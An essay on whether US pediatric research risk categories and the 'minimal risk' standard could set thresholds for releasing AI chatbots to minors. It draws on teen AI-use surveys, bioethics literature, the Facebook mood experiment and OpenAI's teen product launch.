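# Using Pediatric Research Risk Categories to Decide Which AI Products Minors May Use

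## What are the pediatric research risk categories, and why consider them for AI?

US federal rules sort research on children into four categories, based on how much risk the child bears and whether the child could benefit from taking part. A review committee assigns each study to a category, which determines whether the study may go ahead and who must agree to it. The rules date from 1983 and cover drug trials, blood tests, psychological tests and many questionnaires, but not the release of a commercial product.

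AI companies, and the legislators and regulators who oversee them, now face a similar decision about which products are safe enough for minors (people under 18), who already use chatbots in large numbers. A deployment threshold is the level of risk, or of evidence about risk, that determines whether a product may be released to a group of users. The main reason to look to research ethics is that the field has about forty years of experience with broadly similar thresholds for children.

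### Minors' use of AI

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) draws on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17. It found that 86% used AI in some form and 24% used it daily. The 86% includes children who have only seen AI summaries above their search results, so the chatbot figures are more informative. Overall, 67% had used a chatbot, ranging from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

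*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings for teens aged 13 to 17. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teens and their parents in September and October 2025 and found that 64% of the teens used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. Only about half of the parents said their teen used chatbots, a gap that matters for any safeguard that depends on parents.

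Most of this use is mundane. In the Pew survey, 57% of teens had used a chatbot to look up information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or emotional support or advice (12%). Common Sense Media found more personal use, with 37% of the children who use AI having discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. However, the two surveys differ in the ages they covered, the wording of their questions and the group each percentage is based on.

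There are also some signs of trouble. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had told or shown them something that "wasn't OK" or was not meant for someone their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult. A fifth of AI users, and 42% of daily users, said a month without AI would be hard. Daily users were also more likely to feel lonely at least some of the time (54%, against 33% of children who use AI less than monthly or never), but this may be because lonely children turn to AI more. These are children's own reports at one point in time. They are reason to investigate whether AI harms children, but very weak evidence of how severe any harm is or which products cause it.

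Pew submitted its survey questions about chatbots to an outside ethics board, which approved them after a review meant to protect the people answering. The research rules did not require any such review of the chatbots themselves.

### Review boards, and why children get extra rules

The committee is an institutional review board (IRB), which must approve a study on people before it starts. According to the National Academies' *Regulatory Framework for Protecting Child Participants in Research*, a chapter of a 2004 report, the board has at least five members, including one concerned mainly with science, one concerned mainly with other matters, and one with no tie to the institution. The board checks that the researchers have kept risks as low as a sound design allows and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. After approval, it reads progress reports on bad reactions,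 withdrawals and the reasons for them, and it can suspend or end the study if unexpected serious harm occurs. The legal requirement covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, but many institutions use the same process for all their studies on people.

Informed consent is much of what makes it ethical to expose adults to research risks. An adult who understands a study can accept a real risk for no personal gain, and the rules set no fixed ceiling on that risk as long as it is reasonable given what the study might teach. A child cannot give this consent. *Research Involving Children* (1977), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which shaped the US rules, described the problem as children's "reduced autonomy and their incompetency to give informed consent."

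Parents can agree to research on a child's behalf, but the Commission deliberately called this "permission" and reserved "consent" for what people decide for themselves. Permission is a weaker justification than consent for exposing someone to harm, so limits on risk provide some of the protection that consent gives adults. Above a certain level of risk, a parent's permission is not enough. The Commission was most explicit about infants and other children who can neither agree nor object. It accepted research on them only if a parent or another suitable adult protects them throughout and the risk is strictly limited.

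The ethicist Paul Ramsey went further, arguing at the time that children should take part in research only if they stood to benefit directly. The Commission disagreed because untested practices also hurt children. It gave the example of newborn care, where some accepted procedures had proved dangerous and research was needed to learn the right levels of oxygen and fluids.

*The ethics of psychopharmacological research in legal minors* (Tan and Koelch, 2008) describes the same difficulty with psychiatric drugs. Strict protections discouraged studies in children, so doctors kept prescribing drugs "off-label" (outside the ages and uses that regulators had licensed) with little evidence about safety. A general chatbot built for adults but used by 12-year-olds is in a loosely similar position. A strict rule about who may use it does not by itself produce evidence about how it affects children.

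### From the National Commission to Subpart D

Congress created the Commission in a 1974 law, and its eleven members included physicians, lawyers, ethicists and psychologists. Their 1977 report made ten recommendations. Numbers 3 to 6 sorted research by risk and benefit, and these became the four categories. The members had little difficulty accepting two of them. Research with no more than minimal risk was acceptable with the usual safeguards, and so was riskier research in which the risky intervention might help the child who received it, because doctors and parents weigh similar risks and benefits in ordinary care.

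The difficult question was whether to allow research that poses more than minimal risk and offers the child no benefit. Some commissioners wanted to prohibit it. Others answered that a ban would block important studies and spare children only a little extra risk. The majority recommended allowing it within narrow limits. One of their reasons, which is also relevant to consumer products, was that parents already let their children ski and play contact sports, where the risk is more than minimal and the benefit is questionable. Two commissioners, Cooke and Turtle, dissented from this recommendation but no others.

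The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the scheme in March 1983 as Subpart D, the part of the federal research rules (45 CFR 46) that protects children. Subpart D closely followed the Commission's recommendations.

### The four categories

The risk categories are defined relative to minimal risk, which means harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Reviewers have long disagreed about how to interpret that definition. *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022), draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, describes a "minor increase over minimal risk" as a slight increase that poses no significant threat to the child's health or well-being, where any harm should be temporary and leave no lasting damage.

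The conditions in the table follow HHS's published text of Subpart D. Most of the medical examples come from *Children in Research*, Stanford IRB's guide for the university's researchers. The chemotherapy example comes from *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011). In every category, researchers must also make adequate provision for seeking the child's agreement, which the rules call assent, and the permission of parents or guardians.

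| Category | Conditions | Parental permission | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk (46.404) | The study presents no greater than minimal risk. | One parent can be enough | A blood draw |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit (46.405) | The expected benefit to the child justifies the risk. The balance of benefit to risk is at least as good for the child as under the available alternatives. | One parent can be enough | A new cancer chemotherapy |
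| Minor increase over minimal risk, without direct benefit (46.406) | The risk is only a minor increase over minimal. The procedure is reasonably similar to what these children already go through or can expect to. The study is likely to yield knowledge of vital importance about their disorder or condition. | Both parents, with exceptions such as a parent who has died or is not reasonably available | A lumbar puncture |
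| Special federal review (46.407) | The study fits none of the other categories, but the IRB finds a reasonable opportunity to learn more about a serious threat to children's health or welfare, or to prevent or ease it. The Secretary of HHS, after consulting experts and hearing public comment, finds that the study fits an earlier category after all, or that it offers this opportunity and is ethically sound. | Both parents, with the same exceptions | Muscle biopsies in healthy children |

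Suppose researchers want to test a new leukemia drug in children with the disease. The drug's risks are far above minimal, but it might help the children who take it, so a review board would consider the study under 46.405 and compare the drug with existing treatment.

Suppose the researchers also want an extra bone marrow sample that plays no part in anyone's care. The drug's possible benefit cannot justify taking the sample, because the board judges each part of a study separately, a practice called component analysis. With local pain relief, the sample might count as a minor increase over minimal risk, and the board could approve it under 46.406 if it were likely to yield vital knowledge about leukemia.

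The researchers could not use 46.406 to take the same sample from healthy children for comparison. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) explains that healthy children in a comparison group who would not benefit may face no more than minimal risk. The researchers would have to drop that part of the study or ask for federal review.

The four categories depend on the possible benefit to the child as well as the risk, so their order does not quite match rising danger. A study under 46.405 can be much more dangerous than one under 46.406, because 46.405 sets no fixed limit on risk and instead weighs it against the good the child may get from the study. Once a risk is more than minimal, the board has to ask whether the intervention might help the child before it can know how much risk is too much.

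Most minors who open a chatbot have no disorder that the product is meant to study, so if the scheme were applied to AI unchanged, almost no products would fall under 46.406. An ordinary consumer product would have to be shown either to pose minimal risk or to be likely to benefit its young users enough to make up for the risk.

### FDA, international and European rules

The FDA's regulations (21 CFR 50.51 to 50.54) match the four HHS sections one for one. Congress required this in the Children's Health Act of 2000. The agency issued an interim rule in 2001 and made it final in 2013 with *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations*. The main difference is that the FDA commissioner takes the place of the Secretary of HHS in the last category.

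The FDA's version of the categories is more useful for a comparison with AI companies. As the National Academies point out, it applies to research on products the agency regulates even when the funding is private, so drug companies with a commercial stake in the results already work within these categories. Under the FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, an investigational drug is unlikely to count as minimal risk for children, but some investigational devices could, depending on their design and use.

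International codes have tended to be stricter than American rules about research that offers the child no benefit. According to Tan and Koelch, the common reasoning behind the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki and the codes that build on it is that research on vulnerable patients may carry more than minimal risk only if it has a clear prospect of helping the individual participant at least as much as current treatment would. This excludes the "minor increase" over minimal risk that American rules allow in research without direct benefit to the child.

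European rules also give more weight to the child's developing judgment. Under the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, a minor's opinion counts for more as age and maturity grow, whereas an American IRB decides whether the children in a study are capable of assent and whether to require it. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is broader than any research code because it makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children, including those of legislatures and administrative authorities. That would cover a regulator deciding about a chatbot. Tan and Koelch wrote in 2008, so their account is a better guide to the general approach than to the current details of European law.

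### What could carry over to AI

There appears to be no published proposal that applies the whole scheme to AI products. Doing so would mean extrapolating from rules written for clinics and laboratories. Three parts of the scheme might work for AI products too.

The practical appeal of risk tiers is that they would base scrutiny on each product's risk, instead of asking a single yes-or-no question about age for all AI. A math tutor whose likely harms are similar to those of an ordinary school day might qualify as minimal risk and need little more than routine safeguards. A companion chatbot, which gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user across conversations, would probably need closer review.

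The benefit test would apply to any product above the lowest risk tier. The developer would have to give good reason to expect that the product helps the child who uses it, and that nothing safer would help that child as much. Revenue would not count, nor would model improvements from children's conversations, because neither benefits that child. Even trained reviewers sometimes misapply this test. Levine and colleagues cite a survey in which 10% of IRB chairs wrongly counted payment to participants as a direct benefit, and a company judging its own product has a stronger motive to overstate the benefits.

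Assent would give the child a say, whereas most existing safeguards involve only the parent. Subpart D defines assent as affirmative agreement, and failing to object does not count. A 14-year-old who taps through a terms-of-service screen to reach a chatbot has not assented by that standard.

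## Is releasing an AI product to children comparable to research on them?

Legally, releasing an AI product to children is not comparable to research on them. Subpart D adds protections for children to the Common Rule, a set of federal research rules that many agencies share. An ordinary product launch falls outside both. The moral comparison is closer, but how close depends on why research on children has special limits.

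### What the law counts as research

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge," which roughly means knowledge about more than the people in the study. A human subject is a living person whom an investigator studies through intervention, interaction, or the use of the person's identifiable private information. The Common Rule covers research on human subjects only when it has a federal connection, such as agency funding.

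A company that releases a homework chatbot is offering a service, and usually no agency funds or regulates the launch as research. The lack of a federal connection matters more than the company's purpose in determining whether the Common Rule applies. Suppose the company randomly gave half its teenage users a warmer-sounding chatbot, measured how lonely each group felt a month later, and published the results. That would be human subjects research by any reasonable reading of the definition, but the Common Rule would still not bind the company if it funded the study itself.

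According to Marshall University's guidance for researchers, the FDA's definition of research instead covers experiments on people that involve a "test article," meaning a product the agency regulates, such as a drug or medical device. A company testing a chatbot as a treatment for teenage depression might therefore need an IRB's approval, while one selling a companion chatbot as entertainment normally would not.

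### Research and practice

The Common Rule's definition of research follows the National Commission's *Belmont Report* (1979). The Commission separated research from "practice," which it defined as interventions that aim solely to improve the well-being of an individual patient or client and have a reasonable expectation of success.

Practice does not become research just because it is new or benefits other people. A surgeon who tries an untested technique because it might help the patient is engaged in practice, although the Commission thought that radically new procedures should become the subject of formal research at an early stage. The Commission also counted vaccination as practice, even though it protects people besides the child who gets the shot. But it wanted a board to review any activity that contains an element of research.

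In *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, Beauchamp and Saghai describe a "segregation model" that treats research and practice as mutually exclusive. They write that federal regulations still follow it.

A product launch doesn't fit well as either research or medical practice. The company need not be testing a hypothesis, so the launch is not research. But the company also wants to make money, so it is not acting solely for the user's well-being, and nobody has to show a reasonable expectation that the product will help. Doctors can practice without a review board, but they have professional duties to their patients and can lose their licenses. A chatbot launch therefore doesn't deserve the lighter oversight that medical practice gets merely because it is not research.

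In a footnote, the Commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical research. It left the question to a successor body.

### The case for the analogy

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have used it too little to judge its risks and benefits from experience. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design would not be. Releasing an experimental technology is in effect a social experiment, even if nobody planned it as one.

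Van de Poel draws part of his reasoning from David Collingridge's "control dilemma." A technology is easy to change early on, before anyone knows what it will do to society, but may be too entrenched to change by the time its effects are clear. He proposes introducing technologies gradually, watching what happens and being willing to stop.

John Danaher, discussing this argument on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), contrasted the iPhone with a revolutionary cancer drug. People would have insisted on a decade of trials for the drug, but Apple could sell the phone to everyone at once.

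Chatbots for minors fit van de Poel's description fairly well. Their long-term effects are unknown, and the history of social media suggests they may stay unknown for some time. In *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, Masiello (2025) was struck by how little scientific consensus there is, after two decades, about what social media does to young minds. Masiello's firm works for several AI companies, which have an interest in presenting the evidence as unsettled, but the point about social media does not depend on that.

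The companies also learn from their users. OpenAI's request for proposals for its Economic Research Exchange (2026) describes research based on the company's product and usage data. Outsiders may see little of such data. Masiello notes that social media companies have had few incentives to share theirs with researchers who might criticize their products.

The first children to use a product bear some risk for other people's gain. They run into faults that nobody has found yet, and much of the benefit of finding those faults goes to the company and to children who use the product later.

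Van de Poel developed sixteen conditions for acceptable experiments of this kind, partly by comparing the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's criteria for IRB approval. Before release, developers should exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. Afterwards they should monitor the effects, scale up deliberately and let people withdraw. Vulnerable people should be left out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit from the technology, or some combination of these.

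Van de Poel's condition on vulnerable people resembles Subpart D but sets no limit on risk. He also requires only a reasonable expectation of social benefit, because he thinks the effects of an experimental technology are too poorly known to weigh precisely. A chatbot that helped most teens and seriously harmed a few might meet that benefit requirement, whereas the benefit test in Subpart D concerns the child who bears the risk.

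He also replaces individual consent with approval by democratically legitimate bodies, because the people affected may be impossible to identify, each of them could veto something that benefits society, and the information they need may not exist. The first two reasons are much stronger for a nuclear plant than for a chatbot, whose users often have accounts and can decline it without stopping anyone else from using it. The third applies to chatbots as much as to any new technology. His framework supports close scrutiny of AI releases to minors, but it does not lead specifically to the four pediatric categories.

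Critics of companion chatbots have described releasing them to children as an experiment. California's Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act (AB 1064, 2025), which the governor vetoed, included a finding that letting children use companion chatbots without adequate protections is "a reckless social experiment on the most vulnerable users." In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the American Psychological Association, Prinstein (2025) said that young people must not become the targets of "a sweeping experiment in chatbot deployment."

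Both also described much of the danger as already known, which does not fit well with the idea of an experiment. The California bill's findings describe documented harms and attribute them to design choices, such as features that prolong conversations. Prinstein said that decades of research on adolescents already identify the urgent risks, so Congress does not need to wait for long-term studies.

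If they are right, companies are releasing products with known hazards, and the natural comparison is to defective products. AB 1064's remedy was closer to product safety law than to research ethics. An earlier draft sorted children's AI products into risk tiers, but the September 2025 text would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot that could foreseeably do certain things, such as encourage self-harm, and it did not require a review board.

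### The case against the analogy

The main objection to the comparison is that children use AI products for their own purposes. When researchers take an extra bone marrow sample from a child for a study, they are using the child to answer a question that matters to other people, which is largely why there are strict limits on research without direct benefit to the child. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis is pursuing her own ends, as she would be with a bicycle or a trampoline.

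Families accept the risks of skiing and contact sports, as the National Commission noted. If regulators held every consumer product to the minimal risk standard unless it offered a proven benefit, they would have to ban a lot of sports equipment. Freedom to choose is also valuable in itself, and parents disagree about what is good for their children.

This objection is right about much of what children do with AI, but a family's choice justifies less with AI than with skiing. Parents know roughly how children get hurt skiing, and they usually know when their child is skiing. The Pew survey suggests that some parents do not know their teen uses chatbots.

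A child may also want only part of what the product does. A child who opens a chatbot for help with algebra has not obviously chosen to receive unsolicited messages designed to keep her talking, or to have her conversations used to train later models. Because these practices mainly serve the company, they resemble research more closely than the algebra help does.

Another objection is that a company can release a product without trying to learn anything from it. A toy maker could put a chatbot in a teddy bear, sell a million of the bears and never look at the conversations. It is a stretch to call this an experiment, since it has no hypothesis or comparison group. Van de Poel accepts that social experiments with technology often have no identifiable experimenter. He thinks a responsible release should include learning.

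The objection is right that the release shouldn't be called research, but it does little to excuse the toy maker. Children face the same risk whether or not anyone is studying them, and harm will probably continue for longer if nobody is. If review were required only when a company wanted to learn something, companies that didn't study their toys' effects would have the easiest path to market.

### The Facebook study and the "A/B illusion"

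A controversy in 2014 was largely about this difference between testing and releasing. For one week in January 2012, researchers changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their news feeds. Some users saw fewer positive posts from friends, and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to use slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened when Facebook cut negative posts. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

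The study caused an outcry, mainly because the users had not given informed consent. The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook, which ran the experiment itself as a private company. Two Cornell University researchers worked on the study, but Cornell decided that its review board did not need to approve it because the two had not collected the data and had seen only the results.

In 2019, Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer proposed closing this gap with the DETOUR Act, which would have required the largest online platforms to get users' informed consent for behavioral or psychological experiments and to have independent review boards approve the experiments. They reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but no version became law.

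As introduced in 2022, the Kids Online Safety Act would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to write guidance for platforms on market and product research with minors, including a standard consent form. Its sponsors have revised the bill several times since. The Senate passed one version in 2024, but the House did not pass it before the session ended.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks much of the anger at such experiments is mistaken. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) describes an "A/B illusion," in which people find it more suspicious to assign users at random to one of two versions of a product than to give everyone either version untested. In *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argue that a company already "experiments" without consent whenever it launches something without knowing its consequences.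 Facebook, for example, had unknown effects on its users' moods from the day it opened.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants and finds that people can object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they accept either policy on its own. In one study, people read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he had the checklist printed on doctors' badges, others that he put it on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to compare them. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

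In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's comments, 18% of those who read about a randomized test complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about the same policy applied to everyone did so, although nobody had consented in that case either.

The effect did not appear for basic income policies, and researchers dispute how far it generalizes. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original result but concluded from six altered versions that it was "neither generalizable nor robust." *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) responded to their work. Meyer's argument about consent does not depend on how common the attitude is, because the attitude would be inconsistent even if only some people held it.

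Meyer and colleagues give the example of Pearson, an education company that randomly assigned schools to one of three versions of its math and computer science software. Two versions displayed encouraging messages while students worked on problems, and the third displayed none. Critics condemned the test, although nobody seems to have objected when the earlier software offered no encouragement. Students who got no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and added encouragement for everyone, it might have made the product worse without finding out.

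Meyer defends experiments by comparing them to launches, but the same comparison could support more scrutiny of launches. If a company needs a review board to give half of its teenage users an untested companion persona, giving it to all of them should require at least as much review. Meyer accepts that society already demands evidence from small groups before releasing new drugs and medical devices, but argues that this would be unworkable for the vast majority of innovations. Calling a launch an "experiment" therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about which AI products for children should be treated like drugs.

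Proposals like the DETOUR Act have the opposite weakness. A company could avoid the review board by skipping the comparison and releasing its preferred version to everyone. If the aim is to protect children, the threshold for review should depend on what they are exposed to, whether in a test or a general release. Many tests would then need little review. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) describes the risk of A/B tests on social media as usually minimal, because they mostly compare messages or formats, but advises more care with sensitive topics and manipulative designs.

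### A precedent from malaria treatment

Researchers have applied the pediatric standard outside research at least once. Tindana, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Deploying triple artemisinin-based combination therapy (TACT) for malaria treatment in Africa*, considered whether doctors should routinely treat malaria with three drugs instead of two. The third drug would slow the spread of drug resistance, which by a conservative estimate would cause more than 116,000 deaths a year in Africa if it became widespread.

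Where two drugs still work, however, the third does little or nothing for the patient. Trials of two triple combinations found them generally safe, with slightly more vomiting. One of the added drugs also caused a small change in heart rhythm, which did not reach a dangerous level. Most of the African patients who would take the extra drug are children.

Tindana and colleagues knew that no research rule applied to this routine care, but they used the minimal risk standard because the children's position was similar to that of children in research without direct benefit. Each child would bear some additional risk for other people's sake, and a parent would have to agree on the child's behalf. The treatment as a whole clearly helps a child with malaria, so they applied the standard only to the additional risk from the third drug.

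The same approach could work for an AI product. A reviewer would look for the parts that expose a child to additional risk mainly to benefit the company or future users, and ask whether that risk is minimal. In an AI tutor, those parts would include a feature that encouraged the child to disclose personal problems so that the company could train a better model, but not the explanations of algebra.

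The precedent has limits. Tindana and colleagues were discussing ethics, and no regulator had to enforce their standard. The drugs had also been through clinical trials, so people could estimate the additional risk. And the aim was to prevent deaths from malaria, which is a better reason to expose a child to risk than a company's revenue. If even that aim justifies only minimal additional risk, it is hard to see why a commercial one should justify more.

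### OpenAI's research on teens

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for minors on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are automatically placed in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported that the global rollout should take about two weeks.

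Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for independent studies, up to $1 million per project. The topics include friendships, emotional development, the potential effects of AI on teens' lives and whether safeguards work. The company planned to choose projects by November 13 and wanted an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate.

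Applicants who want to study minors must describe their ethics review and how they will handle consent, age-appropriate assent and, where appropriate, parental consent. They must also have a plan in case a teen discloses harm or imminent danger. A psychologist who wanted to interview 50 teens about ChatGPT would have to do all of this, but no research rule required OpenAI to do so before moving its teenage users to the new product.

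It would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of experimenting on teens before considering the ethics. Many of these teens were already using ChatGPT, and the new version added protections, including break reminders and a ban on romantic language. Delaying it until the studies were finished would have left them with a less protective product. A review board comparing the release with the available alternatives might well have approved it.

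OpenAI's grants fund research on how teens' use of AI relates to their development and which safeguards keep them safer, so the company evidently considers these questions open. That weakens any claim that existing evidence shows such products are low-risk over the long term.

It is also unclear from the program's terms how much the public will learn. Internal experts and advisors choose the projects, and the company may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. OpenAI strongly encourages researchers to publish but does not require it. However, one selection criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, regardless of whether they favor AI companies. If a study that finds harm goes unpublished, though, other companies could unknowingly expose children to the same risk.

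### Which parts of the analogy survive

Releasing an AI product to children differs from doing research on them because most children use AI for their own purposes and receive many of the benefits. Treating a whole product as a study without direct benefit would be too strict, because it would rule out useful products along with harmful ones.

Consent is as much a problem for product releases as for research. A 12-year-old has the same difficulty judging the long-term risks of a companion chatbot whether it is offered as a product or as part of a study. Product releases also share the uncertainty of research, but only when the product is new in ways that matter to children. A reading tutor with years of good results is not very experimental in van de Poel's sense, even if it runs on AI.

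The strictest research limits also apply to individual product features that expose a child to additional risk mainly for someone else's benefit. Suppose a companion chatbot sends a lonely 13-year-old unprompted messages at night because they increase the time users spend in the app. The company would have to show that the messages themselves help her or that they add no more than minimal risk. Showing that the chatbot helps with her homework would not be enough.

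## How low is minimal risk, and can it be measured for a chatbot?

Whether a companion chatbot's unprompted messages at night add no more than minimal risk depends partly on evidence about the messages and partly on how reviewers interpret "minimal risk."

### The parts of the definition

The federal definition of minimal risk compares the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" in a study with those of daily life or routine examinations. A reviewer therefore has to judge how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. A study can carry a fairly high chance of a bruise and still be minimal risk, but any chance of death has to be extremely small.

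The definition covers more than physical injury. "Discomfort" includes brief fear or embarrassment, and the Institute of Medicine committee also counted psychological harms such as depression and social harms such as disapproval from peers. It advised reviewers to consider how long a harm lasts and whether small risks add up. A single needle stick is normally minimal risk, but many in a short period may not be. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that a child uses every day.

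The comparison with daily life is the main difficulty, because the regulations do not specify whose daily life. The National Commission's 1977 definition referred to "healthy children," but the regulations left those words out. The preamble HHS published with its definition in 1981 referred instead to the daily lives of the people in the study.

### Whose daily life?

If reviewers follow the preamble, minimal risk means whatever level of risk is ordinary for the children being studied. Ethicists call this the relative reading. A child who already lives with more danger could then face more danger in research.

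A court case about lead paint shows why this is a problem. In the 1990s, researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore tested how well cheaper repairs reduced lead exposure in old rental houses. They compared houses with different levels of repair by measuring lead in the dust and in the blood of young children who lived there. Two families sued, alleging that the researchers had not properly warned them about lead in their homes. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court allowed the lawsuits to proceed and sharply criticized the study.

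Defenders of the study replied that many of these children would otherwise have lived in houses with at least as much lead. If true, that is a serious point in the study's favor. But under the relative reading, a partly repaired house would count as "minimal risk" for poor children in Baltimore simply because lead was already part of their lives, though nobody would call it minimal risk to move a child there from a lead-free suburb.

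Lanphear, Paulson and Beirne (2006), in *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards*, quote a description of such reasoning as "a kind of societally induced double jeopardy." They still support some trials with disadvantaged children, because well-meant repairs can increase exposure to a hazard, as past efforts to remove lead and asbestos did for many children. They suggest giving the comparison group something useful, such as help with preventing injuries, or the same repairs later.

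Few official bodies defend the relative reading. The Institute of Medicine committee rejected it as unjust. Levine and colleagues report that a federal advisory committee recommended in 2005 that reviewers use the risks of "normal, average, healthy children living in safe environments." Wendler (2006) notes in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* that without such a limit, the daily-life standard would seem to permit enormous risks for children in war zones. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this problem by referring to daily life in a "stable society."

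A companion chatbot does not pose minimal risk just because it is safer than the one a teen already uses. An AI company might also use the relative reading to argue that its somewhat safer chatbot adds nothing to the daily risk of the teens it hopes to attract, because they already spend their evenings with an unfiltered one. Switching might well be good for those teens, but reviewers assess how a product compares with the alternatives separately from whether its risk is minimal. Nor does that comparison justify offering the product to children who have never used a companion chatbot.

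### Checkups and charity work

Some guidelines define minimal risk by comparison with routine examinations only, leaving out daily life. The advantage is that a healthy child's checkup involves a short and fairly well-known list of procedures.

The list of routine tests may be too short. Wendler points out that the guidelines endorsed by the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended measuring height, weight and head circumference and testing vision and hearing, with a heel stick at birth as the only invasive test. If these tests set the limit, almost no research that carries any risk would be allowed. The Institute of Medicine committee described a fuller checkup, which could include blood tests, immunizations and, for adolescents, questions about sex and smoking.

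This standard gives a clear answer for some AI products but not for others. The committee counted standard intelligence tests as routine, and an AI math tutor similarly asks a child to solve problems. But a companion chatbot telling a child that it missed her isn't like anything in a checkup.

Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, objects that a checkup is done for the child's own good, so its risks are a poor guide to the risks she may bear when she doesn't benefit. The minimal risk limit is meant for those cases.

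Wendler has elsewhere proposed a better standard for this purpose, the risks that society accepts when children do charitable work. Children who plant crops, visit the sick or collect donations do so to help strangers, much as children in research help strangers. Binik replies that this standard excludes infants, who do no charity work, and that charity is only one of the worthwhile activities in which children take small risks for others. For example, parents also take children to religious festivals to promote tolerance.

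The charity standard has a different weakness when applied to AI products. A child who puts up with a faulty feature so that a company can improve its product may help later users, but she is also doing unpaid work for a business. The reason people admire children's charity work doesn't apply, even if the risk is no greater.

### Why should everyday risks be acceptable?

That leaves the most widely used standard, the daily life of healthy children. But the fact that children face a risk every day does not show that anyone should impose a similar risk on them.

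One common justification is that research replaces other activities. A child giving blood is not on the playground, so she swaps one small risk for another. Binik observes that this argument fails when the effects outlast the procedure, as when a child takes an experimental drug and then rides her bicycle. The same problem arises with chatbots. An hour of conversation might replace an hour of television, but if the chatbot has encouraged a girl to skip meals, the danger continues after she closes the app.

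Binik's own justification is that people accept everyday risks as a reasonable trade-off between safety and the lives they want to live. Most parents don't look up accident statistics before driving a child to the grocery store, and Binik doubts that the statistics would change their minds. The comparison uses only the everyday risks of children who are doing well, with good health, close relationships, time to play and so on. It also includes the usual precautions, such as wearing a seat belt on a car trip.

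Wendler objects that people ignore everyday risks largely because they judge risk badly. They overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, so their habits carry little moral weight. Many risky everyday activities, such as playing on a playground, also benefit the child. Binik answers that many others, such as riding along on a parent's work errand, do not, and that people focus on some risks over others partly because of what they value.

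Binik's argument is more convincing for cars than for chatbots. Societies have had about a century to learn what cars do to children and to add seat belts and car seats. Companion chatbots have been common for only a few years, so it is too early to take their popularity as evidence that people have weighed the risks and accepted them.

A more radical reply is that no list of activities can define minimal risk, because calling a risk "minimal" is a judgment that it is low enough to accept. The Institute of Medicine committee cites a review board that approved as minimal risk a study in which healthy 6- to 10-year-olds stayed overnight in a hospital and received hours of infusions through two intravenous lines. In its minutes, the board compared the risk to the risk a child might face playing in traffic. Anyone who rejects that comparison but accepts one to riding in a car is already using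 some other idea of acceptable risk to choose between them.

This is largely right, but comparisons are still useful. A board that has to name its comparison is easier to correct than one that reports only a feeling about the risk, and someone did later reclassify the hospital study as a minor increase over minimal risk.

Rid, Emanuel and Wendler's *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* proposes an explicit method for comparing research risks with everyday ones. Reviewers list the possible harms, rate the severity of each on a seven-level scale, estimate its likelihood, and compare that with the likelihood of equally severe harms in an acceptable everyday activity. The scale runs from "negligible" to "catastrophic" and includes psychological harms. A month of moderate insomnia is "moderate," a psychotic episode is "major," and major depression that recurs over decades is "severe," the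 same level as paraplegia.

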